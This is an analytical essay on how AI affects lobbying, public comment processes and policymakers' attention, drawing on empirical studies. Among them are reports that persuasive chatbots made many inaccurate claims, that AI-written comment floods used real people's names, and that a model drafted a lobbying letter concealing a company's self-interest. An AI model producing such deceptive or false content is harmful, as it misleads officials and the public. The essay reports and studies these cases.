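Lobbying revenue offers one way to test whether clients pay for contacts. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24% when the senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. A loss of expertise can't explain it, because lobbyists know as much about policy after the senator leaves as they did before.

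An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found the sharp drop in a small group of unexpected departures, where clients were less likely to have seen the exit coming and left early. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen put the loss at $177,000 a year in a 2010 column, *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists*, using a slightly lower estimate of 20%.

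The lobbyists still kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, either because of their expertise or because they knew other people in Washington. The drop could also have two causes. When a senator leaves, his trust in a former aide stops being useful, and so does the aide's tacit knowledge of what he will accept. An AI system with good enough records might reproduce that knowledge, but it would have a harder time reproducing the trust.

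Bertrand and colleagues studied the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 people. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to the politician's campaign. This rough measure picks up only about 40% of the pairs in which a lobbyist used to work for the politician. Even so, when a politician changed committees, for example from health care to defence, connected lobbyists were more likely to start working on the new issue. The overlap in new issues was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the statistical controls.

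Clients also paid more for contacts than for expertise. A specialist in the relevant issue added 3–5% to the price of a lobbying job, while someone connected to a relevant politician added 8–10%. When Congress suddenly became interested in an issue, specialists in that issue didn't earn more, because generalists began lobbying on it too. Expertise was apparently easy to replace even before chatbots existed. The largest lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

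Expertise sometimes got lobbyists a hearing across party lines. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of non-specialists. A technical researcher may therefore reach some offices that a better-connected partisan can't. But specialists from the other party made up less than 8% of a typical politician's contacts.

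In these studies, lobbyists' contacts were scarcer than their expertise, which suggests that AI will lower the price of expertise first. But the lobbyists competed only with other people, so the results can't show what a client would pay for a human lobbyist once AI could do most of the rest of the job.

### Who gets the meeting

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, directly tested whether identifying people as donors gets them more access. In the summer of 2013, a liberal group called CREDO Action emailed 191 congressional offices to ask them to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described the members as donors, while the otherwise identical emails to the other 127 described them as constituents.

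| Met with at least | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The label had little effect on whether the group got a meeting but a large effect on whom it met. The figures for chiefs of staff and above come from only eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

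The emails were identical except for the label, so better writing can't explain the result. A language model could have written all 191 emails, but writing them wouldn't have made any constituent a donor. However, the experiment is weak evidence that access depends on personal trust. The emails didn't name the attendees or say that they had given to that particular politician, yet the two-word label was enough to get some of them a meeting with someone more senior. An AI agent that could truthfully use the same label might have done as well.

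Better access may not have changed anything, either. Only nine more legislators, the same proportion of each group, sponsored the bill during the study, and Congress never voted on it.

### Changing a stranger's mind

AI is already good at persuading strangers. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

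In another set of experiments, on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found larger effects than video advertisements usually have (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect on voters outside the experiments is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long. All these models are old now, and current ones may well be more persuasive.

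The methods that worked in these conversations differ from those of lobbyists, whose clients pay extra for someone who knows a particular senator. Packing the conversation with facts helped most in the British experiments, and a model could persuade someone this way without knowing anything about them. Giving the model details such as the participant's age, party and initial opinion added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

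Lobbyists also rarely try to change a legislator's mind. Hall and Deardorff report that lobbyists concentrate on allies, avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided. A legislator can already hear about a bill from party leaders, colleagues, committee staff and voters, so one more argument adds little. The persuasion experiments are therefore good evidence about campaigns aimed at the public and about the communications adviser's job, but much weaker evidence about the government-affairs lead's job.

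### Keeping a promise

The factual claims in those conversations were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive model, with the most persuasive instructions and training, would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation and that 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. Hall and Deardorff write that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, but a survey participant never meets the model again and has no way to punish it.

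Repeated dealings encourage honesty because breaking a promise can end a valuable relationship. Suppose a lobbyist gains 10 units a year from her relationship with a senator, and each year it has an 80% chance of lasting another year. Its expected future value is 10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 40. If the senator would cut her off for breaking a promise, she will keep it unless breaking it gains her more than 40. If the senator is likely to retire and the chance is only 20%, the expected value falls to 2.5, and she will break the promise for any gain above that.

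This calculation requires somebody to have something to lose, but the lobbyist need not be human. An AI agent has no career to protect, but the trade association that runs it has a reputation to protect, and associations already keep promises after the staff who made them have left. A legislator could trust the agent as far as she trusted the association to keep the agent's promises. The association would probably want a person to approve important promises, but one director could do that for many conversations. So the need for trust may protect the jobs of a few senior people, but not those of the staff who now handle routine contact.

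Personal relationships also help politicians tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones. Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, then a Republican leader in the House, who wrote in 2006 that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were complete mysteries to them. Without long-standing relationships, he said, there was "no way for us to tell the difference". AI can reduce this problem for facts, because a member's staff can have a model check a lobbyist's figures during the meeting, but it can't check whether the lobbyist will support the member next year.

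Coalitions depend on promises of that sort. In the coalition that defeated the federal moratorium on state AI laws, for example, artists worked alongside AI safety groups. If Congress had offered the artists a new copyright law in exchange for dropping their opposition, the other members would have needed to believe that the artists would refuse. AI could have drafted the joint letters and found wording that everyone liked, as the Habermas Machine did for strangers with nothing at stake. But to judge whether the artists would refuse, their allies would have looked at how the artists responded to the last tempting offer they received.

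An organisation that used AI agents could also build a record of this kind, but it would take years, and the agents would change during that time. A partner who trusted last year's model has little reason to assume its replacement will behave the same way. People change jobs too, but their reputations go with them.

### When the conversations are recorded

AI may eventually acquire tacit knowledge too. The lobbyist in the first example watched the committee chair for years and learned what she feared. A model with ten years of her office's messages and meeting transcripts might find the same pattern, and perhaps some that he had missed. The congressional press aide who gave Claude his text messages has already done this on a small scale, and his database updates itself after each conversation. Another office has been looking into giving AI its boss's past statements so it can write in the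 boss's voice.

The argument is convincing for knowledge that nobody had bothered to write down, but less so for sensitive bargaining, because people who know that a meeting is being transcribed can leave the important part for a private conversation afterwards. Much of the bargaining over SB 53 left no public record. A record also shows only what the chair accepted in the past. If she faces a new challenger or moves to another committee, the old pattern may mislead both the model and her former aide.

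Recording does even less to replace trust. A model with a perfect archive might predict that the chair would accept the two-year delay, but she still has to believe that the sponsor won't remove it from the final bill. She might take his word, or the word of a lobbyist who has kept such promises before, but the model's prediction gives her no reason to believe the delay will stay in.

Recording could also change who can do the work. Archives are private, so a lobbying firm with twenty years of messages would have a much better model of Congress than a new AI safety group. A researcher who left a laboratory to join such a firm might learn in months what used to take years, which would make a late move into politics easier. But the next recruit could learn it just as quickly, so the knowledge would do less to make either of them hard to replace. Both would still have to earn the trust of the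 people they negotiate with.

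## Policymakers' attention when arguments become cheap to produce

Clients pay lobbyists for their contacts partly because officials don't have time to listen to everybody. Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Hapgood (2018) credits him with shifting the discussion from too much information to too little attention. If AI can write a competent policy memo for almost nothing, the bottleneck becomes the time officials have to read it.

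Suppose a legislator's office can read 200 submissions a week. If 400 arrive and staff pick at random, they read half. If 4,000 arrive, they read 5%. Real offices don't pick at random. If 100 of the submissions come from people the staff know, and staff read those first, strangers compete for the other 100 places.

| Submissions in the week | Chance if staff pick at random | Chance for a known sender | Chance for a stranger |
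|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 100% | 33% (100 of 300) |
| 4,000 | 5% | 100% | 2.6% (100 of 3,900) |

Known senders lose nothing, and their advantage over a stranger grows from 3 times to 39 times, although the quality of the memos hasn't changed. A newcomer can avoid most of the penalty by writing for an organisation the office already trusts, so the flood hurts new organisations more than new employees of established ones.

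The example assumes that the office can't read faster and can't tell which strangers' messages are worth reading. AI might change both, but long before officials had AI to help, they had to deal with messages that took less effort to produce.

### Telegrams, direct mail, email and web forms

Nobody counted the political jobs that earlier communication technologies created or destroyed, so we have to infer the effects from who did the work.

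In 1935, while Congress was debating a bill to break up the holding companies that controlled much of the American electricity industry, its members received a large number of telegrams opposing it. Representative Denis Driscoll of Pennsylvania became suspicious because so many of his came from people whose surnames began with the first letters of the alphabet. A Senate investigation under Hugo Black found that people working for a utility company had signed telegrams with other people's names. The scheme didn't need canvassers to persuade real customers to object, though it still needed messengers and clerks. Congress passed the bill anyway, with a clause that required the industry's lobbyists to disclose their work.

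By the 1970s, fundraisers such as Richard Viguerie were using computers to store lists of supporters and print letters addressed to each by name. A consultant with a good list could do what had once taken rooms full of volunteers. Work shifted towards people who built lists and wrote appeals. Congressional offices bought computers too, and used them to sort mail by subject and send stock replies. Handling this mail became a large part of the job for many entry-level aides.

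Email made sending a message almost free. Britain's Parliament received almost five million pieces of post in 2005 and now gets fewer than a million a year, according to PoliticsHome, because email has taken over. Although there was less post to handle, the staff who write replies had more work. Lilly (2026) argues in *Casework Crisis* that the growth in casework, meaning help with constituents' individual problems, is keeping MPs from their other roles. In the United States, many congressional offices replaced open email addresses with web forms that ask for a home address, so that staff can set aside messages from outside the district.

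The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, drew more than 22 million public comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). There were fakes on both sides. One college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, and a broadband industry campaign produced about 8.5 million. The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment, according to WNKY's *NY AG*.

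The industry had hired marketing firms to sign up consumers with gift cards and sweepstakes. Nearly all of the firms invented the consumers' responses, according to the attorney general's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). As in 1935, they no longer had to persuade real people to take part. Three firms later paid more than $4.4 million and had to reform their advocacy campaigns, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

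The Commission's repeal of the rules is weak evidence that the comments persuaded anyone. According to the attorney general's report, many of them provided "cover" for the repeal, which suggests that an official can find large numbers of messages useful without believing them.

### Letters from people who don't exist

The fake net neutrality comments were easy to spot because they were copies. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, the political scientists who wrote it, wanted to know what would happen once a language model could make every letter different.

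In 2020, researchers had student assistants write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write more. They then used a program to send 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, and compared how often each kind got a reply.

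Legislators replied to the AI emails only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. There was almost no difference on gun control or health care, and on education the AI emails did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate was about four points lower for the AI emails. Some of the AI emails had obvious mistakes. One came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious.

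This is good evidence that even an early model could write a letter that looked worth answering. It is much weaker evidence about attention, because the reply may have come from an aide and doesn't show that the legislator read the letter or changed their mind about the issue. Each legislator received only about five emails, so the experiment can't show how an office behaves when it knows that thousands of its letters may come from a machine. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, so their letters would probably be harder to detect.

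Kreps and Kriner suggest that software could help, since researchers have built detectors that identify AI text with close to 90% accuracy. But if AI wrote 3,600 of an office's 4,000 letters and people wrote the other 400, a detector that was right about 90% of each group would let through 360 AI letters and 360 human ones. Half of the letters that reached the staff would still be AI text, and 40 human letters would be rejected.

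Even a perfect detector of AI-written letters would not show which ones an office could ignore, because many people now use AI to write letters they mean. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* cites a Guardian report that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office involve AI in some way. An office that discarded them all would ignore real constituents, probably including some who find writing difficult.

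Kreps and Kriner point out that the effort of writing a letter used to signal that an issue mattered to the sender. Officials lose this rough measure of how much people care when AI can write the letter. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings. If they do, advocacy groups will have more use for organisers who can bring people to a meeting and less for people who can write a good template letter.

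### The 20,000 emails in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Agency staff had spent nearly two years on the rules and estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Insiders said the board usually gets only a handful of comments on an item, but it got more than 20,000 emails on this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform.

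The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails.

Three people are enough to show that something went wrong, but not how often. Someone who has just learned that an email was sent in her name might also be more likely to answer. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive said his staff had contacted more than half a million people from the company's database and called the work gruelling. If that is accurate, about 4% of them sent a message, and the company's main asset was its list, much as it was for direct-mail consultants in the 1970s.

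The emails' effect on the vote is also unclear, despite GovTech's headline. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly had an influence. But the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people also attended the meeting, online or in person. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small effect from the emails could have been decisive, but the same is true of every other pressure on the board.

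Planning Magazine describes similar cases elsewhere. In September 2025, county commissioners in North Carolina suspected that emails supporting a gas pipeline came from an organised campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, AI tools allegedly invented comments in the names of real residents. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that by March 2026, California officials were asking for an investigation of the air-quality campaigns.

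### Counting comments at federal agencies

American federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the site most agencies use. The annual average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The increase came from huge organised campaigns on a small number of proposals. These campaigns have become more frequent, while the number of proposals open to comment has not grown.

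AI can't explain most of that growth, because the volume had already risen sixfold by 2015 and ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022. Earlier tools had already made comments easy to send, but AI also makes it easy to word each one differently.

Some campaigners may have been able to inflate public comment counts without writing more comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules, when the true number was about 164,000. The government has since removed the question from the form.

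Inflated comment totals matter less in law than in the news. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal employees, point out that the law requires an agency to consider the distinct arguments in the comments it receives, but not the number of comments. Ten thousand copies of a form letter therefore count as one argument, and staff can deal with them quickly.

Ten thousand different letters take much more work to review than ten thousand copies of one letter. Even if most of them make the same few points, somebody has to check whether any makes a new one. An AI campaign aimed at slowing an agency down could also send it thousands of distinct, plausible but wrong arguments. The extra work would then fall to experts, because a junior clerk can recognise a duplicate but may not know whether an unfamiliar objection to a technical rule is serious.

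### Fees, blocks and batch replies

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public body. They include consultations on energy policy in Japan and local plans in Britain, court claims, and requests for government records. In 87% of the 84 cases, people used AI to help write sophisticated text, then submitted it themselves. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT was released.

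The strain so far has been moderate. Governments responded in just over half of the cases. They made it harder to submit in 17% and introduced their own AI tools in 25%. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions by internet address, and officials in both Japan and Germany dismissed consultation responses in batches.

Schmitz and colleagues expect extra hurdles, such as fees and compulsory appointments, to stop most floods, and these hurdles are the quickest response to set up. But they put off poor and vulnerable people more than others, and they help professional lobbyists, who can pay a fee or turn up in person as part of the job. A government could avoid some of these problems by redesigning its forms and checking identities online, but that takes years.

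In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. According to Planning Magazine, the bill would do this by specifying that AI systems aren't "members of the public" under the laws on open meetings and public records. Agencies would still have to work out which comments came from an AI system, and decide whether a resident who asks a chatbot to polish her letter counts as the letter's author.

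British MPs are less free to ignore people because their constituents can vote them out. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026), who worked in an MP's office for 18 months, describes how campaign emails that took less than a minute to send could take the office hours to answer, even with a bulk reply. She reports that MPs' staff estimate they receive twice as many emails as a year ago, and that 64% say they are struggling to meet the demands of the job. Her office's automatic replies set a longer deadline for answering campaign emails, but constituents often complained that it was too long.

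Those are estimates from people under pressure, and a firmer number shows a decline. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that the British government received 181,927 letters from MPs and peers in 2025, down from 206,515 in 2023. Many of these letters start with a constituent writing to an MP. The fall suggests that MPs' offices are handling much of the extra mail themselves instead of passing it on to ministers, though the figures may also differ because they count different things. mySociety's *New report* (2025) found that campaigning dominates the messages people send to MPs through its website, and an MP's office can answer a campaign email without involving a minister.

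### Proven policies that cities ignore

Floods of letters are an extreme case, but a think tank that sends one careful report to the right department also has to compete for attention. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) measured how often cities adopt good evidence. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine.

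The cities went on to use the new version in only 27% of cases, even though the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit, and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. Cities may have favored changes with larger effects, adopting 17% of the third with the smallest effects and 38% of the third with the largest, but that difference could be due to chance.

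Whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial mattered most. Cities kept the improved version of an existing message in 14 of 21 cases (67%), but kept a message created for the trial in only 6 of 52 (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a schedule and somebody whose job is to send it, so changing the words is easy, while a new letter has none of these once the trial ends. The researchers estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting every change that worked.

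When asked what would have helped them adopt successful changes, city employees said a key factor was making the changes a priority for decision-makers. They ranked this above money, staff or training, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

AI could reduce some of this inertia. A city with capable agents might find it easy to set up and run a new mailing. But AI-written evidence reviews would do little for these cities, because they already had the evidence, and an agent can't start a mailing that no manager has approved. The findings also suggest a practical tactic, which is to attach a proposal to something the government already does. A new question on a report that AI companies must already file would probably be easier to get adopted than a new kind of report. (Cities' letters are a long way from national AI policy, so this is only an analogy.)

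Research can influence officials when it reaches the right person. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings.

In another experiment, the researchers invited officials to a session at the annual convention of the National Confederation of Municipalities. The officials learned that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes, and they received a printed summary to take home. The session made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months later, which implies that about 30% of municipalities would have used the letters without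 the session.

The Brazilian result is more encouraging than the American one, perhaps because the information went to mayors, who set priorities, while the American trials often ran through departmental staff. The Brazilian policy was also simple and brought in money. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the information seemed to have more effect where the municipality was already sending some kind of letter, which fits their account of inertia.

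The researchers already had the officials' attention, which matters for AI safety advocates. The officials were at the convention, and someone had put the topic on the programme. AI could have written the summary, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same summary would have worked as one of 4,000 emails. The American results give little reason to expect that it would.

### When AI does the reading

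Officials can also use AI to read submissions. It could go through all 4,000 in the earlier example and give the staff the 200 that look most useful. A stranger with an excellent memo would then have a much better chance than 2.6%, and perhaps a better chance than the 33% she had before the number of submissions rose. This would partly undo the advantage of known senders and could make policy work more open to newcomers.

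AI can already help sort and answer messages from the public. Britain's Consult tool sorts consultation responses about as consistently as experts do, and mySociety used language models to help analyse 5,400 messages to elected representatives by topic. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust by being more personal and responsive.

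An AI reader still has to be selective. Simon argued in his 1971 essay that an information system saves its users' attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A tool that reduces 4,000 submissions to a page listing their new arguments would do this, but one that writes a careful briefing on each submission would leave staff with as much to read as before.

The public may not accept MPs using AI to answer campaign emails. Davey wants MPs to do this, but she cites a poll in which almost half of respondents opposed MPs using AI in any capacity. People who write to an MP often want to know that a person has considered what they said. If one AI agent writes the email and another answers it, the MP spends no time on the issue and learns nothing from the exchange, unless somebody looks at the email totals.

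Former federal officials also warn that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency that relied on AI to read comments could be vulnerable in court if the tool missed an important objection. For now, that is a reason to have a person check the results, at least for rules that companies are likely to challenge.

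Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, doubts that more capacity would improve decisions much. He argues that if agencies keep the same incentives, AI may help them produce better-looking justifications for what they would have done anyway. An agency that has already decided could use an AI reader to answer every objection without taking any of them seriously. But an agency that wanted to find good objections would benefit a lot from the same tool.

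### What AI readers can't enlarge

A proposal still needs officials' attention after they have read it. Someone has to put it on the agenda, call in favours for it, and find time for a hearing and a vote. AI can do the preparation for all of this, but a legislature is in session for a limited number of days, and its leaders can prioritise only a few proposals.

Suppose a legislator can push three proposals a year. Her staff used to find six good ones in the mail, so each had a 50% chance of being picked. An AI reader now finds sixty, so each has a 5% chance. She is better off because she can choose the best three of sixty. But one more good proposal now helps her much less, and she has more need of someone who can help her choose among them.

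These limits aren't completely fixed. Leaders can combine many proposals in one bill, hand decisions to an agency, or vote on a long list of bills together, as the appropriations committee did when it considered SB 53. Each proposal then gets less scrutiny from the people who vote on it. A legislator could also save time by letting AI choose her priorities, but then her decisions might be human in name only.

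An extra person therefore probably adds more by helping policymakers assess proposals than by sending them more. The Office of Technology Assessment gave members of Congress independent analysis of new technology until it closed in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants to rebuild it, and notes that the six largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. A technical researcher who might write one more proposal at a think tank could, in such an office, tell a member which of sixty existing proposals would work.

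## Lobbying when both sides have the same tools

A small AI safety group can now have a model track bills and draft letters to legislators, but so can the companies that oppose it. An advocate who gets ten times as much done gains no influence if her opponents also get ten times as much done. The effect on each side's relative influence depends largely on whether AI multiplies the work of existing staff or is something the richer side can buy more of.

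### Lobbying software

Fed10, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, sells "AI agents that replace your policy consultants", according to its profile on Altss, a site for investors. The company claims that its agents monitor every bill in the United States, flag those that threaten a client's business and advise on what to do. It says this takes them seconds, while a consultant charging $500 an hour would need days. Huge Magazine (2026) suggests that medium-sized businesses might buy the service, because many can't justify the cost of following the tens of thousands of bills that legislators introduce each year. Large companies have their own government-affairs teams, and small ones rely on trade associations.

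According to YC Tier List, a site that rates start-ups, Fed10's three founders lobbied successfully for a Nevada bill before they were old enough to vote. A "vehicle bill", which legislators use to carry provisions on another subject, once surprised them. Keyword alerts can miss such provisions. For example, an AI developer that searches for "artificial intelligence" won't find a clause in a consumer-protection bill that makes software sellers liable for harm. Fed10 instead tries to match bills to clients by likely impact. The site also calls the founders' technical depth unproven, and only the company claims that its agents can replace consultants.

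After an alert, a lobbyist still has to draft an amendment and decide whom to call. Congressional aides already use general-purpose models for similar tasks. An AI lobbying agent could combine these steps, but judging which committee member might accept the amendment often takes tacit knowledge.

### Nay's experiment

When chatbots were new, models could barely do the first of these steps. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 485 pairs of a congressional bill and a public company. The model read the bill's title, subjects and summary and the company's description of its business. It judged whether the bill was relevant to the company and gave a reason and a confidence level. If it judged the bill relevant, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor requesting changes.

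The model got 75.1% of the pairs right. But the bill was irrelevant in 70.9% of them, so always answering "irrelevant" would have gotten only about 20 fewer pairs right. The model's predecessor, OpenAI's best language model until two months before the paper came out, scored only 52.2%. Accuracy is also an odd measure for this task because it counts missed threats and false alarms equally, while most lobbyists would much rather have a false alarm.

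The model needed more help with the letters. One was for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices. The first draft praised the negotiations, which could have cut the company's income. Nay then told the model that the company wanted to maximise its profits, and that the letter should give broader reasons for the changes it requested. The next draft included a request for negotiators to consider research, manufacturing and marketing costs. The model could write a letter that hid the company's self-interest, but a person had to tell it what the company wanted.

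Nay expected performance to keep improving as the models did. Within three years, Dean Ball was using agents to gather and analyse every state AI bill. Nay also hoped that cheaper lobbying would help nonprofits and individuals more than well-funded organisations, but he conceded that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write.

### A contest for influence

One way to test that hope is a simple contest model in which each side's influence equals its share of the total effort. Ten advocates facing forty opponents would have 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, of the influence. The table shows what happens to these shares when AI adds to the effort on both sides, with effort measured in units of the work one person used to do.

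| What AI does | Smaller side | Larger side | Smaller side's share | Gain from one more advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 20% | 1.6 points |
| Multiplies everyone's work by ten | 100 | 400 | 20% | 1.6 points |
| Adds what each side can afford | 10 + 10 | 40 + 200 | 7.7% | 0.35 points |

When AI multiplies everyone's work by ten, neither side gains on the other, and officials have ten times as much to read. The smaller side still can't refuse to use AI, because if only the larger side used it, the smaller side's share of the work would fall from 20% (10 ÷ 50) to 2.4% (10 ÷ 410).

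The result changes when organisations can buy AI effort. Each can run as many copies of an agent as it can pay for, so budget matters more and headcount less. In the third row, the smaller side doubles its effort but still loses more than half of its influence. An extra advocate there adds less than a quarter of what she would have added before.

That row assumes that officials treat bought effort and human effort alike. If personal dealings made up half of influence and AI couldn't supply them, the smaller side would keep 20% of the personal half and have 7.7% of the other half, or about 14% overall. Personal contacts would then protect small groups a little, unless the larger side also hired more people.

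The model may also give too much weight to numbers. If the fortieth advocate mostly repeats what the others have said, one crude correction is to compare the square roots of each side's effort. The smaller side then has a third of the influence at 10 against 40, and 22% at 20 against 240. Buying AI effort still helps the richer side, but less than it does without the correction.

### When fifty states were too many to track

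Some lobbying tasks are useful only when done on a large enough scale, and AI can help the smaller side most with these. Suppose one person can follow the bills in five states, so following all fifty takes ten people. The smaller side has only ten staff, so it assigns two to follow ten states and eight to lobby. The larger side has forty, so it assigns ten to follow every state and thirty to lobby.

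Now suppose that important bills come up in five of the fifty states. The smaller side can expect to notice one of them, and it puts all eight of its lobbyists on that bill. The larger side spreads its thirty evenly, so it has six on each bill. The smaller side has a 57% share of the influence on the bill it noticed and none on the other four, for an average of 11% across the five.

If AI does the tracking on both sides and one person on each side checks it, the smaller side has nine lobbyists and the larger side has 39. If both spread their lobbyists evenly over the five bills, the smaller side has 19% of the lobbyists on each. AI has freed nine people on the larger side and only one on the smaller side, but the smaller side has still gained because it can now contest all five bills instead of one. It could also put all nine lobbyists on the most important bill instead of the one it happened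 to notice.

One person can already run a policy tracker. Natasha Najdovski alone maintains AI Policy Watch, a non-commercial site that follows federal AI policy, and she built it with substantial help from Claude and other coding agents. But Fed10 also offers cheap tracking to medium-sized businesses, some of which will oppose new rules once they hear about them. And a group that notices a bill in Montana may still have no one who knows a legislator there.

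The gain could also disappear if Congress overrides state AI laws. Advocates would have only one legislature to watch, which they could do before AI, and the larger side could concentrate its money there. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* quotes a description of clients "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level", and says major AI companies favour a single federal standard.

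### Who is paying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Spending on AI lobbying is divided, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives a combined total of $3.17 million for the two companies, which leaves almost $2 million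 for Anthropic, which wants Congress to impose more safeguards. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, including OpenAI's on copyright and cloud computing.

Total spending on AI lobbying is much larger than what these companies spend themselves. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once that year, and *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes them as working overwhelmingly for corporate interests.

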